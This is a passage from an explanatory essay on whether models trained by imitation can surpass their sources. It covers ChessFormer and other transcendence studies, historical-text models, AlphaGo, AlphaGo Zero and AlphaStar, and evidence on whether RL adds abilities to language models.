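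|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The model learned nothing new between the top row and the bottom row, and its training used no reward. Low temperature removes scattered errors, but it makes the model repeat a common mistake every time.

When a model learns from several sources, choosing its most probable answer amounts to a vote among them, which the most popular answer wins even without a majority. The winner may be an answer that no single source favours. Suppose two experts each give the right answer 45% of the time. The rest of the time, one gives wrong answer A and the other gives wrong answer B. A low-temperature model of either expert alone would always be wrong. A model of both gives the right answer a probability of 45% and each wrong answer 27.5%, so at low temperature it is always right.

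Zhang and colleagues also prove that this works for experts who each know a different part of a subject and guess at random elsewhere. Suppose ten experts each know the answers to a different tenth of the questions and guess at random among five options on the rest. Each expert scores 28%. On any given question, the right answer gets 10% of the probability from the expert who knows it and 18% from the others' guesses, while each wrong answer gets 18%. The most probable answer is therefore always right. The proof depends on the guesses being random, however. If the nine experts who don't know the answer share a misconception, the most probable answer is wrong.

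### Chess models that learned from weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on human play, using about a billion games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character of a game's written record. ChessFormer 1000 saw only games by players rated up to 1000, and the limits for ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500 were 1300 and 1500. The models received the moves and result of each game, but no board, rules, player ratings or reward.

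Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game. The researchers had already estimated Stockfish's Lichess rating by matching it against the Maia bots, programs that imitate human players of known strength.

At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although a closer analysis in the same paper puts ChessFormer 1000 nearer 1450. By the standard rating formula, a player with a 500-point lead should score about 95 points in 100 games, so ChessFormer 1000 would have easily beaten the best players it learned from. These two models surpassed their sources only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass its sources at any temperature.

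The researchers used Stockfish's evaluations to find where the improvement came from. In 100 games by ChessFormer 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's average chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40%. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. The chance of winning rose only slightly in most positions, but by more than five percentage points in a few. This fits the way weak players often play sensibly until they blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders.

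The model can't be taking a literal vote on each position, because after about 15 moves almost every game has reached a position that nobody in the data had reached before. It must treat similar positions alike, so that moves from one game count as votes in another. This is plausible because Zhang and colleagues found that ChessFormer's internal representations group positions partly by who is winning.

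"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" attributes the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity. For positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, it measures how widely players' choices spread over the legal moves. The spread shrank as the rating cap rose. On this account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Players rated 1500 lack the same knowledge as others at their level, so a vote among them can't supply it.

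The explanation is plausible but not well established. The diversity measure covers mainly openings and endgames, because middlegame positions rarely repeat. Also, no model got much beyond a rating of 1500, so a network of this size that isn't given the board position may play at about that level whatever games it is trained on. Training the same network on games by much stronger players would help distinguish between the two explanations.

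A rating of 1500 is also far below that of a strong human player. Zhang and colleagues caution that denoising, their word for removing errors in this way, gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. ChessFormer refutes the claim that a model trained only to imitate can never surpass its sources, but it leaves open whether a model that imitates the best players could surpass them.

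### Denoising, selection and generalization

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can outperform its sources: denoising, selection and generalization. To test these, they built an artificial world in which they knew exactly what each source knew. The world was a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations, such as a person joined to an employer. They took its structure from Wikidata, a large public database, and had an OpenAI model replace the names with fictional ones so that no pretrained model could already have learned the answers.

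The researchers then simulated experts, each with its own copy of the graph. In each copy, some links were right and others led to a wrong entity of the same type, such as the wrong country. The experts produced paragraphs of simple sentences from their copies, and the researchers trained GPT-2 further on those paragraphs. They then tested whether the model could complete sentences about the true graph.

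In the denoising experiment, all the experts knew the same share of the facts and made independent errors. When each expert knew 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 experts completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly at temperature 0. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 scattered their answers over many wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' own, as expected from Proposition 1. Denoising removes the experts' independent errors, but it can't recover a right answer that was less common than a wrong one, or one that no expert gave.

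Selection deals with some shared mistakes, because it depends on who writes about what. Suppose that a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions in their own field correctly and 30% in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the doctor writes 80% of the text about medicine, a perfect imitator scores

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

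This beats both sources at temperature 1, without a vote. It doesn't contradict Proposition 1, which assumes that both sources are equally likely to write about any given question. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat two experts this way only if each expert writes more, on average, about the questions where that expert is the better of the two.

They divided the graph's links into 5,000 clusters and gave the experts different areas of knowledge. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the graph. It did better the more strictly the experts kept to what they knew. Even in the least strict version, an expert was five times as likely to write down a fact from a fully familiar cluster as one from a completely unfamiliar cluster, and people on the internet may keep to what they know less strictly than that.

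Selection can make a model match the best specialist in each subject, and no person can do that in every subject. But on cardiology questions, the model still can't do better than the best cardiologist unless denoising also removes some of that cardiologist's errors.

Generalization concerns questions that no source could answer. For example, one expert might know who a person works for, and another might know which city that employer is in. Neither could say which city the person's employer is in, but a model that learned from both has the necessary facts. Abreu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. To teach the format, they also included as many as 80,000 two-step facts whose parts were both known to one expert. The test questions always combined facts from different experts.

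| Training or answering method | Accuracy on questions that need two experts |
|---|---|
| Shortcuts based on which entities and relations occur together | 20% |
| All 80,000 two-step examples | 34% |
| The same, with single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| The same examples, with the model writing out the intermediate step | over 60% |

The model knew nearly all the single facts, so most of its errors came from failing to combine them. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, but Abreu and colleagues point out that experts can supply only a limited number. Writing out the intermediate step, known as chain-of-thought, helped much more. It splits a question that nobody could answer into two that somebody could, so the model can use selection for each.

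Generalization could in principle go much further than combining two facts, because each conclusion can serve as a premise for the next. A new theorem that follows from known results would be an example. The experiment doesn't show how well models handle such chains, and generalization can't reach a fact that the sources' facts don't imply. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also leaves out skill discovery, their term for acquiring an ability that no source had even part of. Silver and Sutton's claim about discovery is mostly about skill discovery.

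### Wrong labels and weaker teachers

Image recognition provides an extreme case of denoising. In *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), David Rolnick and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks were still more than 90% accurate. A random label is right one time in ten, so for each image the right digit received about 11 of the 101 labels and each wrong digit about 10, and this small lead was enough for the networks to learn from. If the wrong labels had all named the same digit, that digit would have far outnumbered the right one.

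Discarding the disagreement before training may even make a model worse. Uma and colleagues, in a survey cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that models tend to do better when trained on all the conflicting labels than on the majority's choice alone. The split between labels gives the model information about which cases are doubtful.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, to perform a task and had it label new examples. They then trained the much larger GPT-4 on those labels, errors included, and it outperformed the small model. When they added a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident answers even where the small model's labels differed, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

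The experiment was a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves. It shows that a strong model can imitate a weak teacher in the last stage of training without falling to the teacher's level. But GPT-4 had already acquired the relevant abilities in pretraining, and it mainly learned from the labels which task to perform. Since those abilities came from human text, the experiment doesn't show whether human text limits them.

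### Asking for someone better than anyone in the data

Sutskever suggested to Patel that a capable model could extrapolate from ordinary people to a person of exceptional insight. That would be another way for a model to outperform the people whose text it imitates.

The closest experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe involves the Decision Transformer, a network trained to predict sequences of actions together with the score that each sequence earned. A user can then ask for a higher score than any in the data, and the network can sometimes achieve it. This supports Sutskever's idea that a network can extend a pattern beyond its sources. However, the training isn't strictly imitation, because the scores indicate which actions were good.

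The suggestion could be tested in chess by training a model on games by players rated up to 1500, with the players' ratings at the start of each game, and then prompting it for a game by a player rated 2500. ChessFormer can't be tested this way because its training data didn't include ratings. A model trained this way could learn how play changes between 800 and 1500. It might continue the trend by making even fewer blunders, but it's less clear why it would learn from the trend a strategy that no player below 1500 understands.

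When a model is trained on ordinary text, the request may also fail because that text contains similar requests. When a passage introduces the words of the wisest person who ever lived, an ordinary writer usually made those words up, so a model with a low loss will predict what such a writer would write. In cases that never occur in the training text, the loss doesn't depend on the model's answer, so the answer depends on how the network happens to generalize.

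### Models that know nothing after a given date

According to the *Popular Science* article *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s*, language models can only produce text based on their training data, and so can't write about scientific breakthroughs that haven't happened yet. Researchers can test this common sceptical view by training a model only on old text and asking it about later discoveries. Demis Hassabis proposed the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on an article in *Nature*, describes his proposal.

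Several groups have built models of this kind. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on Polish text from before 1918, gives the sizes of two of the models in the table.

| Model | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens from before 1900 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913 |
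| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 |

Even talkie was trained on less than 2% as much text as Llama 3. If any of these models fails, the cause may therefore be its small size and limited data more than any limit on what imitation can achieve.

The most direct attempt to reproduce Einstein's discoveries with a model is Machina Mirabilis, a project by the independent researcher Michael Hla. He trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that physicists could already make at the time, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it the elevator thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model occasionally came close, once proposing that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which resembles the idea of light quanta. But 张 reports that it failed in most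 cases and mainly imitated the language of old physics texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

Hla's model also goes beyond pure imitation. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists further training on physics texts, then on example answers, and finally RL. The model also had help from someone who already knew the discovery and could choose the right observations and thought experiment, which was a large part of the original work. Its failures are more telling because it had this help, and its one near miss is less impressive.

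Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the same kind of test in *Introducing talkie* but have not yet reported a result for it. They suggest asking their model for inventions such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, or for Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They have instead tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 can write programs in Python, a programming language that appeared six decades later. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem.

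They did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, but they solved some problems, and larger models solved more. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as evidence that talkie understands inverse functions. This is a tiny generalization beyond the training text, and the examples supplied everything specific to Python.

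Machine transcriptions of old books are full of errors, which makes all these tests hard to interpret. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

The other problem is leakage, where later text gets into the training data because a document has the wrong date or a modern editor has added an introduction or footnotes. Despite a filter, talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. If it produced an idea from 1936, the researchers would have to rule out that the idea had leaked into its training data.

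*A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which introduces TypewriterLM, describes a check for leaks of text from after a model's cutoff date, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The researchers ask the model about each event and measure the surprisal of a description of it, which is higher when the model gives the description a lower probability. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, but a wrong answer shows that there was no leak only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff, which a weak model may fail to do. The historical models' surprisal rises around their cutoff dates, as it should if the filtering mostly worked. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for talkie in a test on nearly 5,000 events, with the sharpest increase for events of the 1950s and 1960s.

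Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that larger models of this kind would pass Hassabis's test. In *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), he distinguishes abduction, which invents an explanation, from deduction, which derives consequences from premises, and induction, which infers rules from many cases. He grants that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it couldn't come up with those assumptions.

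According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, his reason is that networks learn from errors in their predictions, and Newton's physics made almost none. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit. A system that only reduced errors would have explained the shift by adding an undiscovered planet, as astronomers of the time did. Einstein instead started by imagining a person in free fall who feels no weight.

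Zahavy is right that the data alone did not require general relativity. But physicists before 1915 also faced a conflict between theories. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light. A model could find this contradiction in the text without a new measurement, and resolving it would be closer to the generalization that Abreu and colleagues studied than to guessing an unknown fact. The model might still not find the right resolution, and nobody has shown one doing so from text of the period.

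A result from orbital mechanics gives some support to Zahavy's doubts. In 2025, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. According to 张, the model learned something about the systems but did not find the single law of gravity behind them all. It arrived at a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong.

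*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, a 2026 paper on AI and theoretical physics, recommends giving a model the observations from Einstein's time and the requirement that theories be consistent, then checking whether it finds principles like his. Artificial worlds with hidden laws would allow the same test without the risk that the model had seen the answer in its training data.

Researchers can also test current models on work published after their training data ends. *InquiTree* (2026) tests whether AI agents can retrace the investigations behind 30 scientific papers. The agents struggled with papers published after their cutoff dates. Most such agents have had a good deal of reinforcement learning, so imitation alone can't explain their difficulties.

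On narrower problems, models have reached results published after their training cutoff. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models from two openly available families to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. They counted a discovery when a model exactly reproduced an answer published after its cutoff. The models made such discoveries, which contradicts the simple version of the sceptical view, although the discoveries were new members of a known class rather than new principles.

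The models made more discoveries when the researchers raised the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. An old statistical result explains why. If 10 of the 100 birds someone has recorded belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 10%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear once estimates how much of the truth is missing from the data. A well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match the real frequencies, assigns about that much probability to statements absent from its training data.

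Most unseen statements are false, so the same reserve of probability also produces errors. Let γ be the average chance that one of the model's plausible new guesses is true. The ratio of discoveries to errors among these guesses is then

γ / (1 − γ)

The model makes one error for each discovery if γ is 1/2, and four if γ is 1/5. Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much of a model's output can be discoveries. If no plausible guess has more than a 1/5 chance of being true, and 10% of the training statements are facts seen once, the limit for a well-calibrated model with ample data is about 2%. A model can avoid these errors by staying within known facts, but then it discovers nothing. To go beyond them, it needs some way to find out which of its guesses are right.

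## What happened when game programs stopped learning from human play?

The result of a game shows a player which guesses were right. A program can learn from records of human play, from the results of its own games, or from both, and the same rating scale measures its strength either way. Researchers can also train the same network design once on human games and once on its own, so that a difference in strength comes from the training. Google's DeepMind made this comparison with Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A typical Go position allows about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and programs were slow to master the game.

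### AlphaGo began with human moves

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used two stages to train the network that chose AlphaGo's moves. In the first, the network learned to imitate human players. It received 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, and training raised the probability it gave to the move the human player had made. This is next-token prediction with moves in place of tokens. The network correctly predicted 57.0% of the moves in games it had not seen, while the best result from other research groups was 44.4%.

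In the second stage, a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. Its only reward came at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made its moves in that game more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. This penalizes good moves in lost games, but over many games the moves that tend to lead to wins become more probable. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network when neither looked ahead at possible continuations. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

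The complete program did look ahead, using a tree search that follows promising sequences of moves, evaluates the resulting positions, and spends more time on the moves that turn out well. In this search, the imitation network was a better source of candidate moves than the stronger network from the second stage. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on a single best one. However, the search evaluated positions better with a network trained on the stronger network's games.

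AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. A program that learned from human moves had therefore surpassed the people who made them. But it also used reinforcement learning and search, so its victories don't show what imitation alone could have achieved.

### AlphaGo Zero started from random play

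*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program trained without the imitation stage. The researchers warned that even reliable expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to copy it. AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go but no human games, and its first moves were random.

For each position, its network gives a probability p for every move and an estimate v of who will win. A tree search guided by these numbers then runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The share of simulations that try each move becomes a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than p does. The program picks its moves according to π until the game ends, with a result z of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training then lowers the loss

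l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over all the moves. (The full formula has another term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large.) The first part teaches the network to predict the winner. The second part is a cross-entropy loss, as in language models. AlphaGo Zero's network thus still learned by imitation, but it imitated its own search. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network something better to imitate. A fixed collection of human games can't improve in this way.

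For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS. Both networks trained for about three days, and both used the search when they played. The human-trained network correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a separate set of professional games, while the self-play network predicted 49.0%. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. A larger self-play network that trained for 40 days predicted 51.3% of the professional moves, still fewer than the human-trained network, although by then it played far better than any professional.

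It is less clear which network was better at predicting who would win. The paper's text says the human-trained network was, but its table lists an average squared error of 0.207 for that network and 0.177 for the self-play network, where lower is better. The KGS games were also between amateurs, so a network trained on the games of top professionals might have played better, and the experiment doesn't show by how much.

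Silver and colleagues then held a tournament in which each program had five seconds per move. The table lists the larger version of AlphaGo Zero, which had played 29 million games against itself.

| Program | Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play by the newer method | 4,858 |
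| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

The smaller version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none after 72 hours of training. But AlphaGo Master is more relevant to language models because, like them, it began with imitation and went on to RL. It beat top professionals in all 60 of its online games in January 2017, so learning from people at the start did not hold it at their level. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Human games may have held it back a little, but it also used hand-designed descriptions of the board that AlphaGo Zero did without, so the 327-point Elo gap between them can't be attributed entirely to human data.

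Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was 2,130 rating points weaker (last row of the table) and would have won only about 2 in 100 games against AlphaGo Lee. Most of the program's lead over people therefore depended on computation during the game.

In DeepMind's announcement of *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's strength to no longer being limited by human knowledge. The program's development is consistent with this. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It was also slow to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

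### AlphaStar needed human games to get started

StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time, gave a different result. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, which first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The researchers then trained it on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. This was nearly pure imitation, although choosing winners' games gives a network some information about which play was good.

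AlphaStar's reinforcement learning stage lasted 44 days. In StarCraft, strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, so a program that plays only its latest version can cycle through the same strategies without improving. AlphaStar therefore played against a league of past versions and of opponents trained to find its weaknesses. The researchers entered it anonymously on the game's official online ladder, once for each of the three playable races.

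| Race | Rating after imitation | Rating after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

After imitation, AlphaStar had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. This was far below the players whose wins it had studied last, whereas the chess model ChessFormer 1000 had outperformed the players it learned from. Imitation can thus leave a program well short of the people it copies because it hasn't learned everything in the data, not because their level is a limit. After RL, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players. That is still within the human range, so learning from results doesn't guarantee superhuman play either. The researchers had limited how fast AlphaStar could act so that the contest would depend more on strategy than speed.

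Vinyals and colleagues also tested what happened without human data, in a simplified version of the game with one map and one race. On a scale where a program that never acts scores 0, they obtained these Elo ratings:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL with no human data | 149 |
| The game's own "very easy" program | 418 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
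| The same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

They attribute this to the difficulty of exploration. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, because using them well takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Random variation almost never produces that sequence, so the program never learns that aircraft are worth building. Human games contain examples of such strategies. These test runs were shorter than the full training, and a longer run without human data might have got further. Even so, the results are evidence against concluding from AlphaGo Zero that human data only gets in the way. In Go, random play always ends with a winner, so the program can improve from there. StarCraft allows about 10²⁶ choices at each step, and starting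 from random play led to almost no progress.

### Programs took decades to pass the best players, then kept improving

The history of game-playing programs offers another way to look for a barrier at the human level. If the best human play were a natural limit, programs should have improved more slowly or stopped improving near it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, estimated how long programs took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human player in chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020), Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020) and draughts, also called checkers (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020).

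| Game | Beginner level | Level of the best player | Time between | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years | At least 14 more years of progress |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years | Perfect play from the opening position in 2007 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years | At least 3 more years of progress |

The early dates are rough. The chess date comes from a chart that cites no sources, and AI Impacts calls its draughts data somewhat unreliable. The later dates are also debatable. The chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove greater strength overall, so AI Impacts uses 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 and Kasparov's was 2851. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994 before illness forced him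 to withdraw.

By July 2020 the best chess program was rated 3558, while the highest rating any person had ever reached was 2882. Programs gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year between 2006 and 2020. People and programs are rated against different pools of opponents, so the comparison is approximate, but it shows no sign that progress slowed at the level of the best human player. Draughts programs did reach a limit, because perfect play by both sides leads to a draw and nobody can beat a perfect opponent. The rules of the game set this limit, which is above the best human play.

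Most of these programs never learned by imitating people. As Silver and colleagues explain, programs became superhuman at chess and draughts by searching ahead and estimating the value of the positions they reached. Programmers supplied the human knowledge, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) notes that adapting such programs to other problems took significant human effort. In Go, the strongest programs before AlphaGo used predictions of human moves to guide their search and reached only a strong amateur level.

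The crossing times are therefore weak evidence about imitation, since they reflect hardware and program design at least as much. A forum post, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, estimates that faster computers account for 30% to 50% of the recent progress in chess programs and better algorithms for the rest. Programs also sometimes cross the human range quickly. In image classification, they went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years, according to AI Impacts (2020).

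### What game programs had that language models often lack

Kahn reports that Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to pursue superintelligence with the methods that worked in games. Three of the six cofounders who joined in September 2026, Wojciech Czarnecki, Junhyuk Oh and Chris Apps, were among the researchers who found human data critical to AlphaStar. Silver grants that human data is useful, but he compares it to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and learning from experience to a renewable source, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*.

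The methods depended on conditions that are rare outside games. The rules of Go never change, and AlphaGo Zero had an exact copy of them, so its search could work out the position after any sequence of moves. No such rules exist for predicting how a patient will respond to a treatment or a voter to a speech. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* explains that Silver proposes using a world model instead, an internal simulation with which an agent predicts the consequences of its actions. A later program he worked on took a similar approach and mastered chess, shogi and Go without receiving the rules in advance, but games with fixed rules are much easier to model than a patient.

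The reward in Go is also exact and easy to compute, because a program can count the final score and winning is the whole aim of the game. For an essay or legal advice, the reward has to come from a judge who may be wrong, or from consequences that take years to appear.

Another difference is how much a program can practice. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games of Go in 40 days, which would take a person about 3,300 years at one game an hour without a break. Programs can't practice this much in every field, since they can't run 29 million clinical trials, for example.

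Go is also a single narrow task, while a language model has to handle whatever people ask of it. Words have their meanings only because people use them that way, so self-play from random letters would never arrive at English. In this respect language is more like StarCraft than Go, because a program needs human data to make its first useful attempts. That is a reason to start with human text, but it doesn't imply that a model must stay at the level of that text, as AlphaGo Master's record against professionals shows.

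The usual reply is that mathematics and programming share several features that made games tractable. The rules of logic are fixed, and a computer can check answers and reward correct ones millions of times. Silver contributed to an early example, AlphaProof, according to Folha de Pernambuco. Google DeepMind reported in July 2024 that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a score at silver-medal level. This result showed that the approach could work in mathematics, but it did not show that the approach could surpass the best mathematicians, because the olympiad is a contest for school students.

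The reply is strong for problems with a definite answer, though such problems differ from games in some ways. A program can pass its tests and still be wrong in cases the tests don't cover, and a proof checker can't distinguish important theorems from trivial ones. Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage, because the opponent improves with the learner. Vinyals and colleagues had to choose AlphaStar's opponents with care, because it learned little from games it was almost certain to win. A mathematical problem doesn't adjust to the model's ability. If every attempt fails, all the attempts receive the same reward and the model has no success to learn from, so someone has to supply problems hard enough for the model to learn something but easy enough that some attempts succeed.

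## Does reinforcement learning add abilities that the text did not supply?

Because reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a language model's own attempts, it can only strengthen solutions that the model already sometimes produces. Some researchers conclude that RL merely brings out abilities that the model learned from its training text. Others report that after RL, models solve problems that they had failed to solve in hundreds of attempts before it. Most of the evidence comes from small models and mathematics problems with known answers, and much of the disagreement is about how to count success.

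### One round of training

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common method for RL with verifiable rewards. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. It then computes an advantage for each attempt, which compares that attempt with the rest of the group:

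advantage = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative advantage.

If two of eight attempts succeed, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. All the tokens in an attempt share its advantage, which means that even a wrong step becomes more probable if the attempt ends in the right answer.

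A problem therefore teaches the model nothing when all eight attempts fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that every reward then equals the average, so every advantage is zero. As a result, the model learns least from the hardest problems, although learning to solve those would extend its abilities most. The advantages are also zero when all eight attempts succeed, but then the model has little left to learn from the problem.

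Problems that the model solves very rarely are almost as unhelpful. If its chance of success is 0.002, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time, so training would have to return to the problem about 60 times, on average, to see one. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the network and could make the model lose the rare solution.

### Success in one attempt and in a thousand

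To find out whether RL has added abilities or only made existing ones more reliable, researchers give the model before and after training many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's pass@k on a test is the average of its pass@k on each problem. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves one with probability 0.3 per attempt and the other with probability 0.002. After RL, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.

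| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.496 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

RL tripled the model's score on a single attempt, but the base model scores higher when each gets 11 or more attempts. A user who gets one answer would prefer the trained model, though a researcher studying which problems it can solve at all would say that it has lost the ability to solve one of them.

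### The case that RL stays within the base model

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. In mathematics, they compared base models with versions of the same models trained by RL. The base models were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME, a contest for strong American secondary-school students. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures, where the starting models had already learned from example answers.

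In most comparisons, the RL models did better when given one attempt per problem, sometimes by nearly 30%. But their base models caught up when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts, and then passed them. On Minerva, another mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell steadily.

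Two further checks supported this conclusion. On AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the RL model could solve. The researchers also measured how much probability the base model assigned to the RL model's solutions. The results suggested that the base model would tend to write similar solutions itself, but this check covered only two problems.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL methods don't produce new reasoning and that the base model sets the limit. They tested six RL algorithms and found similar results. Even with the best algorithm, the model's success rate in one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's success rate within 256 attempts, so by their measure RL was still far from making full use of the base model's existing abilities.

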